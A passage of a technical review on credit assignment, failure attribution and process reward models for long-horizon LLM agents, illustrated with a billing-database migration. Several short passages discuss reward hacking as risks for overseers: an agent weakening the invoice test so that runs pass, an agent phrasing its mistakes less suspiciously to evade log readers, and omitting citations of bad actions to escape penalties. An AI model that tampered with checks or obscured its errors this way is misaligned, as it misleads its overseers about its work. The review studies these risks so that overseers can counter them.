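*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) takes that knowledge from the agent's own language model. Its method, HCAPO, adds the successful result to the prompt and scores each action the agent took by the probability the model now gives it. HCAPO then divides each score by the average score of all actions in the run, because the action's original probability is hard to calculate.

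This substitution can reverse the ranking. Suppose the average score is 0.6. The agent lists the database tables 90% of the time, with or without the hint, so the true ratio for that action is 1, but HCAPO calculates 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. If the hint raises the probability of an unusual and decisive choice from 0.2 to 0.4, the true ratio is 2, but HCAPO calculates 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67. Tan and colleagues limit this problem by ignoring negative hindsight signals in successful runs, but then hindsight can't reduce the credit of a bad action in those runs.

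With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, HCAPO reached a success rate of 91.4% on ALFWorld and 73.8% on WebShop, compared with 77.6% and 66.1% for GRPO. Spreading the credit over neighbouring actions raised the ALFWorld figure to 96.9%. GiGPO had already reached 90.8% and 75.2% with the same model, so the basic version of HCAPO has no clear advantage over it. Zhang cautions that a model shown how a run ended can still confuse luck with a real contribution, and recommends checking its judgments against reruns.

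*GraphHCA* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) calculates the ratio ρ without querying the model. It assumes that the environment always responds to an action in the same way, and that the chance of success depends only on the current state. Under these assumptions, ρ is the chance of success in the next state divided by the chance in the current one. GraphHCA merges identical states from all runs of a task into one network. It sets success to 1 and failure to 0, then repeatedly replaces each state's value with a slightly discounted average of the values of the states that followed it. An action's hindsight credit is the change in the logarithm of this value from one state to the next.

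Merging the runs lets GraphHCA learn from failures. Suppose two failed runs take different actions at the same state, and one then reaches a state from which a third run succeeded. GRPO and GiGPO can't separate the two actions, because both led to failure. GraphHCA gives more credit to the one that led to the more promising state. On ALFWorld it beat GRPO by up to 24.6 points and the best competing method with action-level credit by up to 4.7. It also scored highest on WebShop and on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The assumption of fixed responses suits these simulations better than the migration, where a server may time out on one attempt and respond on the next, and GraphHCA would wrongly attribute the difference to the agent's action.

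### Decide which actions deserve finer credit

Run-level credit is coarse but draws on every run in the group, while local credit may depend on two or three visits to a state. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents GACA, a method that mixes them in different proportions for each action:

advantage = (1 − λ) × run-level advantage + λ × action-level advantage

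This λ is a mixing weight, unrelated to the one in generalised advantage estimation. It equals 0.5 + 0.25c, capped at 1, where c measures how improbable the response was under the model, relative to the average for the run. An average response gets a weight of 0.75, and one that is twice as surprising gets a weight of 1, which means it relies entirely on local credit. The reasoning resembles that behind Li's limit on advantages, since finer credit adds little when the agent was almost certain to make a given choice. But a response can also be surprising because of its wording.

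On ALFWorld with the small Qwen2.5, GACA succeeded 96.9% of the time, compared with 93.1% for the best fixed mixture. Shuffling the surprise scores among each run's actions lowered GACA's success rate to 88.5%, which suggests that it matters which actions get the finer credit. The 3.8-point advantage over the fixed mixture is less certain, because GACA's score comes from a single trained model. In experiments by Feng and colleagues, GRPO's results on the same task had a standard deviation of 3.6 points across training runs.

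*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent identify its own important actions. The agents search for information over runs so long that they must periodically summarise the record to make room. Each summary must cite the earlier turns that supplied critical evidence, and these citations serve as an initial assignment of credit.

An agent could cite every turn, which would make the citations useless, so Self-Credit checks them against other runs of the same task. It treats two searches as the same action if they returned largely the same documents. An action's positive credit increases if at least two successful runs and no failed run cite it, but not if successful and failed runs both cite it. If at least two failed runs and no successful run cite it, it gets a larger penalty. Actions that the agent doesn't cite keep the ordinary GRPO advantage, so an agent could avoid the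 larger penalty by not citing a bad action. The method also assumes that turns contribute independently to the outcome, which is false when a script at action 20 works only with the date format from action 12.

Yin and colleagues trained the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions that require repeated searches of a fixed document collection. Self-Credit beat the strongest competing training methods by 8.5 points with the smaller model and 5.6 with the larger. The test had only 83 questions, so these gains amount to about seven and five more correct answers. On two sets of web research questions, GAIA and xBench-DeepSearch, the gains were 4.9 and 4.7 points.

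### What the experiments leave open

The table compares published success rates for several of these methods on the same tasks, all with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. For GiGPO, it shows the result of the better version on each task.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a value function | 80.4% | 68.7% | Feng and colleagues |
| GRPO | 77.6% | 66.1% | Feng and colleagues |
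| GiGPO | 90.8% | 75.2% | Feng and colleagues |
| HCAPO, basic version | 91.4% | 73.8% | Tan and colleagues |
| GACA | 98.2% | 83.6% | *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* |

These figures can't rank the methods, because the training differed. GACA's developers copied their competitors' scores from other papers and reported their own from the best checkpoint of a longer training run. For the small model on ALFWorld, the best checkpoint was at update 275 and scored 96.9%, up from 92.2% at update 150. They also trained a version without action-level credit, which is close to GRPO. It scored 85.9%, while the GRPO score they copied was 72.8%. That 13-point difference came from something other than finer credit, and it is about as large as GiGPO's entire gain over GRPO.

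Zhang's survey shows that this is a common problem. It covers 69 papers on credit assignment for language models and audits 42 of them in full. Of these, 40 compared their method with run-level credit, and 39 tested their method without its new component. But only 19 fully matched the model, data and computing budget of the comparison. Half of the 42 reported no measure of uncertainty, and only 10 repeated the training, which is the only way to see how much results vary between training runs. The 42 papers aren't a random sample, so the proportions may not hold for the whole field. Few papers on agents use the same tests, and Zhang found no systematic answer to whether a fixed budget is better used for more runs with crude credit or fewer runs with finer credit.

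The tasks are also short. According to Zhang, researchers have tested current methods on runs of 5 to 30 turns, while software agents often take 50 to 100 or more. ALFWorld and WebShop tasks usually take 5 to 20. Even the 40-action migration is outside the tested range, and it lacks the repeated states and immediate verdicts that make these simulations convenient. Finer credit has improved training in almost every published comparison, so it probably helps on short, repetitive tasks. There is much less reason to expect equal gains on long office work.

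### When the comparison or the verdict is wrong

Comparing runs can also mislead when the agent picks its conversion by how messy the old records look. If the harness doesn't save what the agent saw, nobody can correct for this from the record. Zhang proves that in cases like this, the record, the actions and the outcomes may not determine whether an action deserves positive or negative credit. More runs don't help, so someone has to restore the situation and try the other action.

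A flawed verdict causes more trouble, because better credit assignment can make its effects worse. Suppose the firm trains the billing agent on the automated invoice test instead of the 30-day reconciliation. Half of the runs pass, and a run in which the agent weakens the test at action 33 always passes. GRPO gives all 40 actions of that run +0.5, so it encourages the tampering no more than the other 39 actions. With an accurate value function, the estimated chance of passing jumps from 0.5 to 1 at action 33, and that action gets the whole +0.5. The hindsight ratio for weakening the test is 1 / 0.5 = 2, the highest possible in this situation. Both methods correctly identify the edit as the cause of the pass, so the agent learns to tamper from fewer runs than it would with GRPO.

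The same precision could help an overseer who looks at the credits before training on them. If an edit to the test gets most of the credit for a successful migration, the overseer has good reason to check the invoices by hand.

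## Find the action that decided a run

When a migration fails, the overseer can look for the action responsible by replaying parts of the run or by reading the log. To replay, the overseer restores the situation before an action, lets the agent continue many times with that action and many times with an alternative, and compares the success rates. This can measure cause and effect, but only in an environment that someone can copy and rerun. Reading the log and judging which action was at fault takes far less work and needs only the log, but the overseer often picks the wrong action this way.

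### Replay an action and its alternative

Suppose a migration failed after the agent used date conversion A at action 12. The overseer restores the files, the database and the agent's record as they stood after action 11. The agent then reruns the migration from that point 50 times with A and 50 times with an alternative, B, choosing actions 13 to 40 afresh each time. If it succeeds 20 times with A and 30 times with B, the estimated effect on the success rate of choosing A instead of B is 20/50 − 30/50 = −0.2.

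Zhang defines the quantity that this estimates as

Δ = E[R(action taken) − R(alternative) | same situation]

where R is the outcome, and proves that the estimate is unbiased under four conditions:

- Both branches start from the same state, including anything hidden that affects what happens next.
- Both actions are possible in that state, and each means the same thing every time.
- After the action, both branches use the same policy, time limit and test of success.
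- Random events, such as server failures, follow the same probabilities in both branches.

Changing any of these choices changes the question. For example, if a stronger agent finished the migration, it might notice the bad dates and repair them, which would make the effect of action 12 smaller.

Running only the alternative and comparing it with the recorded failure would halve the work, but it is misleading because a correction that seems to rescue a run may only have given the agent a second chance. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) took 62 failed runs by agents doing back-office work for a simulated online shop, restored each at a random action, and replayed the agent's own action. The agents then succeeded 27.7% of the time. Canale and Soulis therefore subtract the success rate with the original action from the success rate with the correction.

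Even a precise estimate of Δ only sets limits on the chance that action 12 caused this particular failure. Of 100 migrations with the worse conversion, about 60 fail. With the better conversion and the same luck, about 40 would fail. The better conversion would therefore have prevented at least 20 of the 60 failures. It could have prevented all 60, if the 40 migrations that fail with it are the same 40 that succeed with the worse one. The chance that the worse conversion caused any one failure is therefore between a third and 1.

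To narrow that range, the overseer would have to reproduce every random event in the run exactly, including server failures and the model's random choices. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, 2026) distinguish this exact replay from replay that only preserves the probabilities, which is enough to estimate averages. They warn that exact replay may be impossible with models that run on a provider's servers.

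### Why text logs can leave the sign of credit unknown

Zhang uses a counterexample to prove that we can't always determine the sign of an action's credit from logs. To adapt it to the migration, suppose half the old databases store dates with the day first and half with the month first. The agent sees the format, but the harness doesn't save it. The agent uses conversion A on every day-first database and B on every month-first one, and all the migrations succeed. The logs show the same history each time, then A or B equally often, then a success.

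Two explanations fit these logs equally well. Perhaps A works on both formats and B only on month-first databases. Using A everywhere would then succeed every time, and using B everywhere would succeed half the time, so A's effect is +0.5. Or perhaps B works on both formats and A only on day-first databases, which makes A's effect −0.5. The overseer can find out which is true by restoring a month-first database and trying A.

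Zhang sorts evidence about credit into four tiers, from strongest to weakest. The first is replay from a restored state. The second is comparison between logged runs, which is valid only if the log contains everything that influenced both the choice and the outcome, and if the agent sometimes takes each action in that situation. The third is a model's simulation of the alternative, and the fourth is a score that only predicts success.

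### Restore more than the files

A restored state can look complete when it isn't. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools fail at random, then restored them from snapshots that matched the originals exactly. The restored copy behaved differently from the live run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of them when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the environment's position in its sequence of random numbers, and saving that position removed every difference.

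Five copies of each state agreed with one another, so the fault showed up only in a comparison with the live run. The experiment used a scripted agent and its final grades never changed, so it doesn't show how much such faults distort replays of real agents. They could still affect averages. If 50 continuations all start from the same position in the random sequence, they may all meet the same server failures, and their average would then reflect only one random sample of those failures.

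*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) tested replay on 94 recorded runs of real software tasks, and 70 replayed exactly. The other 24 printed values that change each time, such as random tokens, and half of them had diverged by step 17. The study dropped these runs because continuing from a different state would not measure the recorded run. If an overseer does the same, the remaining runs may not be typical.

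### Replay every step in training

Replay is easiest when the whole situation is text, because restoring it only means giving the model the same text again. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, used this to train models on mathematics problems. Before and after each reasoning step, their method lets the model finish the solution K times and averages the outcomes:

V̂ = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_K) / K

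Like PPO, VinePPO credits a step by how much it changes the estimated chance of success, but it measures that chance instead of predicting it with a value network.

The usual setting was K = 9. To check the estimates, Kazemnejad and colleagues ran 256 continuations from each step in a test set to get reference values. VinePPO's estimates were within 0.05 of these values for 70–90% of steps, while the value network started lower and reached 65%. For most of training, the value network was little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps. VinePPO was far more reliable.

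The extra continuations made each training iteration up to five times as slow for a model with 1.1 billion parameters and up to twice as slow for one with 7 billion. But the smaller model still matched PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time, and the larger one in two-thirds, because each update was more useful. Nine continuations are too few to diagnose one run, because the standard error of V̂ is 0.17 when the true success rate is 50%.

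### What 40 actions cost

For the migration, the standard error of the difference between two branches with n continuations each is

√(0.6 × 0.4/n + 0.4 × 0.6/n) = √(0.48/n)

The standard error of the estimated gap between branches is 0.098 with 50 continuations per branch and 0.049 with 200. The true gap at action 12 is 0.2, so a test at the 5% significance level would detect it about half the time with 50 continuations and almost always with 200.

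Testing all 40 actions, with two branches per action and 50 continuations per branch, takes 4,000 partial runs. Runs that start from later actions are shorter, so the total is 82,000 actions, the equivalent of 2,050 complete migrations. With 200 continuations per branch, the test takes 16,000 partial runs.

An overseer looking for one large mistake can search with fewer partial runs. If the chance of success is already close to zero before action 21, the damage came earlier, and the overseer can next test the middle of the first half. About six such measurements, or 300 partial runs at 50 each, narrow 40 actions down to one. This works only if the chance of success falls sharply once and stays down, and it would miss an effect as small as action 12's. Alternatively, someone can read the log and name three suspect actions. Replaying those with 200 continuations per branch takes 1,200 partial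 runs.

### When the outcome takes 30 days or can't be repeated

The firm can't test thousands of copies of the migration in the same 30 days, because each copy would need its own month of real billing and the firm has only one set of customers. It could instead replay the migration against a past month whose correct invoices it already knows, and get a result within hours. Replay would then measure each action's effect on that substitute check, so the check has to be one the agent can't edit. Otherwise replay, like an accurate value function, would credit the agent for weakening the check.

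*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives sending an email and deleting a file as examples of actions that can't be undone. An overseer can sometimes replay these in a sandbox with a simulated mail server, but the replay is only as accurate as the simulation.

Oh and colleagues propose a way to score actions that needs no reruns. They divide the probability that the trained model takes an action by the probability that the model would have taken it before reinforcement learning, then take the logarithm. They prove that for an optimally trained model, this score is proportional to the action's advantage. But the advantage is measured in the reward used for training, so if training rewarded tampering with tests, tampering would score well.

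### Actions that work only together

Replaying actions one at a time can count the same success twice. Suppose the script at action 20 works only with the date format from action 12, and the migration succeeds only if both are right. Replacing either action in a successful run causes failure, so each gets a credit of 1, although there was only one success.

The Shapley value, from game theory, avoids this. An action's credit is the amount it raises the chance of success when it is added, averaged over every order in which the actions could be added. With actions 12 and 20, whichever is added first adds 0 and the other adds 1, so each gets 0.5. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025), which applies the method to teams of agents, lists the properties that make it fair: equal contributors get equal credit, contributors with no effect get none, and the credits add up to the total outcome.

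The Shapley value also works when correcting one error isn't enough. If a migration contains two errors, either of which would ruin the invoices on its own, correcting only one still leaves the invoices wrong. Replaying the run with one correction at a time therefore assigns no blame to either error. The run succeeds when both are corrected, so the Shapley value splits the blame equally between them.

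An exact calculation needs the success rate for every combination of actions. Two actions have four combinations, but 40 have 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion. Zhang describes a method called SCAR that samples combinations instead, and applies it to segments of a model's reasoning. For agents, someone must also decide what replaces each missing action, and that choice affects the credit. For example, a command to run a script makes no sense without the action that wrote the script.

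### Decisive errors and contributing errors

To find the action that caused a failure, a reviewer reading the log first needs to define what counts as the cause. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) call a mistake decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. In this hypothetical, earlier actions stay the same and later actions are corrected too. If several mistakes qualify, they treat the earliest as the cause.

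In *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use a looser definition. A step contributes to a failure if it was wrong given what the agent had seen, nothing later corrected it, and it helped cause the failure, even if correcting that step alone wouldn't have rescued the run. They argue that failures often combine several errors, and that annotators with only a log can't rerun the task to check whether one correction would have been enough.

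Suppose the billing agent queries the wrong table at action 5, notices, and repeats the query correctly at action 7. At action 12 it swaps the day and month in some dates, and at action 20 it writes a script that leaves out refunds. The last two mistakes each make the invoices wrong. Under the strict definition, read literally, action 5 is at fault, because the migration would have succeeded if that action and everything after it had been correct. Under the looser definition, actions 12 and 20 are at fault. Annotators can avoid the odd result for action 5 by ignoring mistakes that the agent repaired, which makes action 12 the decisive error. But correcting only action 12 wouldn't make the run succeed, because the refunds would still be missing.

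Runs with several lasting errors are common. Annotators for *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) marked every error in 50 failed runs and found 381, or 7.6 per run. One error in each run counted as critical. The agents later repaired 62% of the others, but 104, about two per run, persisted to the end.

In other failures, no action ruined the run. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) checked 596 failed customer-service runs for a step after which the correct final state could no longer be reached. Only 66 had one. In the other 530, the agent could still have completed the task when it stopped. Those runs failed because of something the agent never did, so it makes little sense to ask which of its actions was decisive.

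### How accurately models read logs

The standard test of log reading is Who&When, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 teams of language-model agents, each labeled with the responsible agent and the decisive step. The best methods in 2025 found the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. On runs of 93 to 130 steps, step accuracy was close to zero.

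The table gives newer results for finding the exact step. None of these methods was given the correct answer to the task. Random guessing finds the right step 19% of the time in the 126 algorithm-generated runs, which have at most 10 steps, and 4% of the time in the 58 runs from a hand-crafted system, which average about 50 steps.

| Method | Model | Algorithm-generated | Hand-crafted | Reported by |
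|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read one step at a time (2025) | GPT-4o | 15.3% | 8.8% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Read the whole log at once | Claude Opus 5 | 46.4% | 22.4% | Bakish and colleagues |
| Influence graph | Claude Opus 5 | 55.2% | 29.3% | Bakish and colleagues |
| Success-only training | Qwen3.5-9B | 16.7% | 10.1% | Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues |
| Label-free attribution | Qwen3.5-9B | 47.6% | 34.5% | Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues |

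In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026) have a model turn the log into a graph that links later work to the earlier work it reused. A second model starts at a suspicious point and follows the links backwards, moving the blame to an earlier step only if it finds confirmation in the original log. The graph added 9 points on the algorithm-generated runs. Better models made a larger difference. Reading the whole log at once, GPT-4o had found 13.5% of the steps in those runs, and Opus 5 found 46.4%.

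Yeh and colleagues train a small network on 100 successful runs to learn how a language model's internal state normally changes from step to step. The network then flags steps in a failed run that deviate from this pattern. This method is 200 to 5,000 times faster than prompting a large model. They report F1 scores, which penalise both missed steps and wrongly flagged ones, 20% higher than those of prompted models on familiar kinds of task and 7% higher on Who&When. These scores are for finding all the steps that contributed to a failure, whereas the low figures in the table are for naming the single decisive step.

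Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, learn instead from failed runs without step labels. Their method scores each step by how poorly the model's internal representation of it fits the patterns of ordinary steps. Steps after a mistake often look worse than the mistake itself because they include error messages and failed retries, so the method shifts some of their score back to the earlier steps that the model attended to. The method still used labelled runs to choose its settings, and each test on hand-crafted systems covered only about 29 runs, so a single run could change the result by more than 3 points.

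When a log is long, a model may settle on a plausible cause before it has read the important evidence. Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, repeatedly tell the model to challenge its answer and look for evidence it hasn't read. On 50 failures with a median log of 286,000 tokens, this raised Claude Opus 4.8's F1 score from 0.471 to 0.608, while asking it only to reconsider gave 0.479. With GPT-5.5, both instructions worked equally well. On short logs such as those in Who&When, there was little evidence left to find, and the repeated challenges often made the model abandon a correct answer.

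Accuracy on realistic work varies widely. The method of Qi and colleagues found the critical step in 53% of customer-service failures, which averaged 29 steps, but in only 24% of coding failures, which averaged 120. *VERSE* (2026) found that reading a log reveals the kind of failure far more reliably than the step that caused it. For example, a reader might correctly conclude that the billing agent mishandled dates but name the wrong action.

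### When the labels are uncertain

These accuracies measure agreement with human labels, and people find the task hard too. The three experts who labelled Who&When spent 84 hours on it, or about 27 minutes per run. They were unsure of 15–30% of their labels and settled those by discussion. Qi and colleagues measured agreement between annotators with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.91 for customer-service runs but 0.67 for the longer coding runs.

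Replaying a run with one action changed can test a proposed correction without relying on labels. Canale and Soulis gave 13 models the logs of failed runs and let each model replace one action. In one run of 44 steps, the agent's email to a customer about compensation was missing or incomplete. Nine models rewrote the email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of five continuations, compared with one of five with the original email. Three models instead looked up an order at step 34, and two of these corrections led to success in three of five continuations, compared with none for the original action. Scoring against a label that named only step 43 would have counted both of these corrections as wrong.

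Across all 62 failures, the best model raised the success rate by 51 points over replaying the original action, though no difference between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When Canale and Soulis scored the models by how often they chose the step most others chose, GPT-6 Astra moved from eighth place to first. Agreement about which step caused the failure is therefore a poor guide to whether a diagnosis is useful.

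Individual diagnoses were also unstable. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed the same failures twice, it chose the same step 74% of the time, and the effect of its correction on a given run differed by 21 points on average. Its average score changed by only 3.5 points. An overseer can therefore trust a pattern across many diagnoses more than any single one.

Log readers also depend on what the agent writes. If training rewarded runs in which the reader found no fault, the agent could learn to describe its mistakes in less suspicious language. Replay would still show the effects of those mistakes, provided the agent couldn't tamper with the outcome. Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that anyone who claims to have found the cause of a failure should either replay the run or use a log reader validated against replays.

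### Successes that nobody reads

People usually diagnose failures, so they miss mistakes in runs that succeeded. Of 100 migrations, about 20 succeed despite the worse date conversion, and an overseer who reads only failures never sees them. That overseer may also blame harmless habits. If the agent skips a backup in a fifth of all runs and this is harmless, about 10 of the 50 failures will include a skipped backup. The overseer can learn that skipping was just as common in successful runs only by reading those too.

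Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an earlier analysis of 150 logs, which found that agents often failed to check their work properly even in successful runs. Methods that learn only from successes, such as that of Yeh and colleagues, may treat such lapses as normal. An overseer can find these lapses by also reading some successful runs and replaying the doubtful ones to see how often they succeed again.

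## Score each action with a model

Replay and log reading need a finished run, but a model can score each action as soon as the agent takes it. An overseer can use these step scores to choose between candidate actions, stop a run early or train the agent without waiting 30 days for the invoices. Research papers call the scores process rewards and a model that produces them a process reward model.

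### What a step score can measure

Suppose the billing agent uses the worse date conversion at action 12. Scorers could give this action very different grades, because they estimate different things:

- Correctness is whether the action contains a mistake. If the command runs and follows the software's documentation, the action may count as correct.
- The chance of success is how often the run succeeds if the agent takes this action and then carries on as usual. Here it is 0.4. Papers write it as Q(s, a), for action a in situation s.
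- Plausibility is how sensible the action looks to a reader. A judge, meaning a language model asked to grade the action, might give it 0.9.

Scoring each step by its correctness suits mathematics, where one wrong line usually spoils the answer. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent's actions often aren't clearly right or wrong. An agent that clicks the wrong button on a website can go back and lose almost nothing. If it has to log in to post a comment, it must first leave the page it wants to comment on, which may look like a step in the wrong direction.

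### Labels from people and from sampled continuations

Human annotators produced the early step labels. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023), they judged whether each step of a model's mathematical solutions was correct. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels but covers only 12,000 problems (*ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla et al., 2025). *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao et al., 2025) used these labels to train a scorer. It replaced a language model's final layer with one that outputs a single number, then trained the model to predict whether a step was correct. Labelling a migration this way would be harder, because the annotator would have to know what each command did to the database and which later scripts relied on it.

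*Math-Shepherd* (2024) replaced the annotators with sampled continuations. After each step, a model finishes the task several times, and the results determine the step's label. In the version Xi and colleagues describe, a step gets a 1 if any continuation succeeds and a 0 otherwise.

This rule measures whether success is still possible, not how likely it is. With eight continuations, the better date conversion has a 99.9% chance of getting a 1 (1 − 0.4⁸) and the worse one has a 98.3% chance (1 − 0.6⁸), so the labels barely distinguish them. Averaging the eight outcomes would give about 0.6 and 0.4, though with a lot of noise. The rule is better at finding fatal mistakes, after which every continuation fails.

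VinePPO samples continuations throughout training. A trained scorer needs them only for its training labels, and then grades new actions with little compute. But collecting those labels still takes a lot of compute for long tasks. Sampling eight continuations after each of the 40 actions in one migration takes 6,240 further actions, as many as 156 complete migrations. Oh and colleagues consider both human labels and sampled continuations infeasible at scale for agents, because runs are long, some actions are irreversible and the environment responds unpredictably.

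Rahman and colleagues avoid both by having a language model check each step of a mathematical solution 16 times and training a scorer on the majority verdicts. On ProcessBench, which tests the ability to find the first wrong step in a solution, this scorer reached an F1 score of 67.5, compared with 66.4 for a scorer trained on labels from a model that could see the correct answer. They explain that seeing the answer biased the labels, because the model tended to approve flawed steps when the final answer was right and reject sound ones when it was wrong. People who grade a migration's actions after seeing the invoices could make the same mistake. This is one argument for foresight approval, where an overseer grades an action by the results they expect from it.

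Repeated checking also made the labels more accurate. Rahman and colleagues labelled 788 steps themselves without seeing the model's verdicts. The majority verdict matched their labels on 89% of steps, compared with 76% for a single check. But voting can't remove an error that the model makes every time.

### AgentPRM: promise and progress

Xi and colleagues designed AgentPRM to estimate the chance of success, which they call promise. They also want it to estimate progress, the change in that chance from one action to the next:

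progress = Q(sₜ, aₜ) − Q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

If e is the scorer's error in estimating promise, its training minimises

½eₜ² + β(eₜ − eₜ₋₁)²

where β sets how much progress counts. A scorer that knew every chance of success exactly would also know every change, so the progress term adds no new information. It changes which errors matter most. A scorer that overrates two consecutive actions by 0.1 each still gets the difference between them right. One that overrates the first by 0.1 and underrates the second by 0.1 gets the difference wrong by 0.2, and the progress term penalises it. This is useful when an overseer wants to know which action made things better or worse.

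Progress equals the action's advantage only if the environment always responds to an action the same way, as GraphHCA also assumes. Otherwise, a server failure in response to action 11 counts against action 12.

AgentPRM gets its labels from ordinary runs using generalised advantage estimation, which combines later changes in the predicted chance of success. The real outcome is the label for the last action, and the scorer's own predictions help set the labels for earlier ones. This avoids having to restart runs, but errors in the predictions can pass into the labels.

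Xi and colleagues tested the scorer by using it to guide a search. At each step, the search tries several actions from each of several partial runs and keeps the ones that score highest. A 2×2 search keeps two partial runs and tries two actions from each, while an 8×8 search keeps eight and tries eight from each. The table gives results on the shopping task WebShop for two sizes of Qwen2.5.

| Scorer | 0.5B model, 2×2 | 0.5B model, 8×8 | 3B model, 2×2 | 3B model, 8×8 |
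|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts the outcome of a whole run | 19.5 | 8.0 | 51.0 | 57.0 |
| Estimates promise only | 30.0 | 57.5 | 50.5 | 54.5 |
| AgentPRM | 30.5 | 62.5 | 61.0 | 76.0 |

A wider search applies more selection pressure because it picks the highest-scoring candidate from a larger set. With the outcome scorer and the smaller model, widening the search made the agent much worse, probably because it found more actions that the scorer overrated. With AgentPRM, the agent kept improving as the search widened, although the promise-only scorer did slightly better in a narrow search on another task, BabyAI. Like replay, the search needs copies of the environment, so the firm couldn't run it on its live billing system.

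The chance of success also depends on which agent finishes the task. *Enhancing Decision-Making for LLM Agents via Step-Level Q-Value Models* (2024) trained a scorer on runs by Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, and used it to choose that model's actions, which doubled its performance on WebShop. The scorer also helped other agents, but by less, because they reached situations and proposed actions unlike those in its training data. Training an agent also changes the situations it reaches and the actions it proposes, so a scorer that was accurate at the start can become less accurate as the agent learns.

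### TRCA: a list of conditions written in advance

Early in training, an agent may succeed so rarely that it can learn almost nothing from outcomes. In *TRCA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) sampled runs from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on several long tasks, and 96.5% of the runs failed. In 85.6% of the groups, no run succeeded, so GRPO would have given every action in those groups an advantage of zero. But human annotators and a language model found that 72.2% of the actions in failed runs showed something useful, such as a valid operation or measurable progress.

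TRCA scores actions against a rubric, a list of conditions that a language model writes for each type of task before training. An action gains points if it reveals useful information (evidence conditions) or completes part of the task (execution conditions), and loses points if it is a command that the environment can't carry out (invalidity conditions). During training, TRCA matches these conditions to what the environment returns, without calling a judge.

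One part of the score gives points every time an action meets a condition, and another gives them only the first time in a run. Suppose the migration's rubric has four execution conditions worth 0.25 each, one of them for running the invoice test. If the two parts count equally, the first test earns 0.25 and each repeat earns 0.125. Ten repeats then earn 1.25, more than the 1.0 for meeting all four conditions once. Repeats would earn nothing if the score used only the first-time part.

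With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, TRCA scored 6.0% to 12.6% higher on WebShop than the methods Zhang, Chen and colleagues compared it with. With the 3-billion-parameter version, its average score on seven sets of search questions was 1.9% to 18.3% higher.

A rubric score measures how much of the list the agent has completed, which indicates the chance of success only if the list includes the conditions that matter. Both date conversions satisfy "the dates are in the new format", so TRCA would give them the same score. A condition such as "the new database has as many customers as the old one" would be more useful, since a program can check it directly.

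### A judge with a plain prompt

It takes less preparation to describe the task to a language model and ask whether each action was good. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RLAnything*, do this three times per action. Each time, the judge reasons about the action's quality and its likely effect on the outcome, then answers +1 or −1. They add the average answer to the outcome of the run:

action's reward = outcome + average of the judge's answers

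The outcome is also +1 or −1. An action gets 0 if the judge approves it three times in a failed run or rejects it three times in a successful one, so the judge can cancel the outcome's effect on an action's score but can't reverse the sign.

The judge's accuracy varied widely across tasks. Before training, it marked 86% of steps correctly in OSWorld, where agents operate a computer desktop. In the household game ALFWorld, a different model marked only 47% correctly, although there were just two possible answers. Training on the combined reward still raised the agent's success rate on ALFWorld from 39.0% to 51.1%, but that reward included the outcome, so the judge's scores may have contributed little to the gain.

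Wang and colleagues then trained the judge along with the agent. This raised the judge's accuracy on ALFWorld to 52.4% and the agent's success rate to 55.6%. When they also adjusted the difficulty of the tasks, accuracy rose to 56.4% and the success rate to 60.2%.

Training multiplies each of the judge's answers by the action's reward. That reward is either zero or has the same sign as the outcome, so training favours an answer only when it agrees with the outcome. In effect, a judge meant to assess plausibility learns to predict success. If the firm used the automated invoice test as the outcome, the judge might at first reject the edit that weakens the test, but whenever its three answers differed, training would favour those that approved the edit.

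### QVal: which scores rank actions best

Researchers usually test a scoring method by training an agent with it. This is expensive, and a bad result may come from the training setup rather than the scores. *QVal* (Hernández-Gutiérrez, Merler and colleagues, 2026) tests the scores directly. It checks whether a method ranks actions in the same order as their Q-values under a strong reference policy. An action's Q-value is how well that policy would do after the action. If the reference policy would succeed 60% of the time after one date conversion and 40% after the other, a good method should score the first higher.

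One study compared 21 methods from seven families in four environments, using six open-weight models and more than 1,200 experiments. The methods included scores based on a model's own confidence and on the similarity between numerical representations of text. Simple prompting consistently beat the specialised methods from recent papers, and methods from the same family performed similarly. These results held across environments, model sizes and types of observation.

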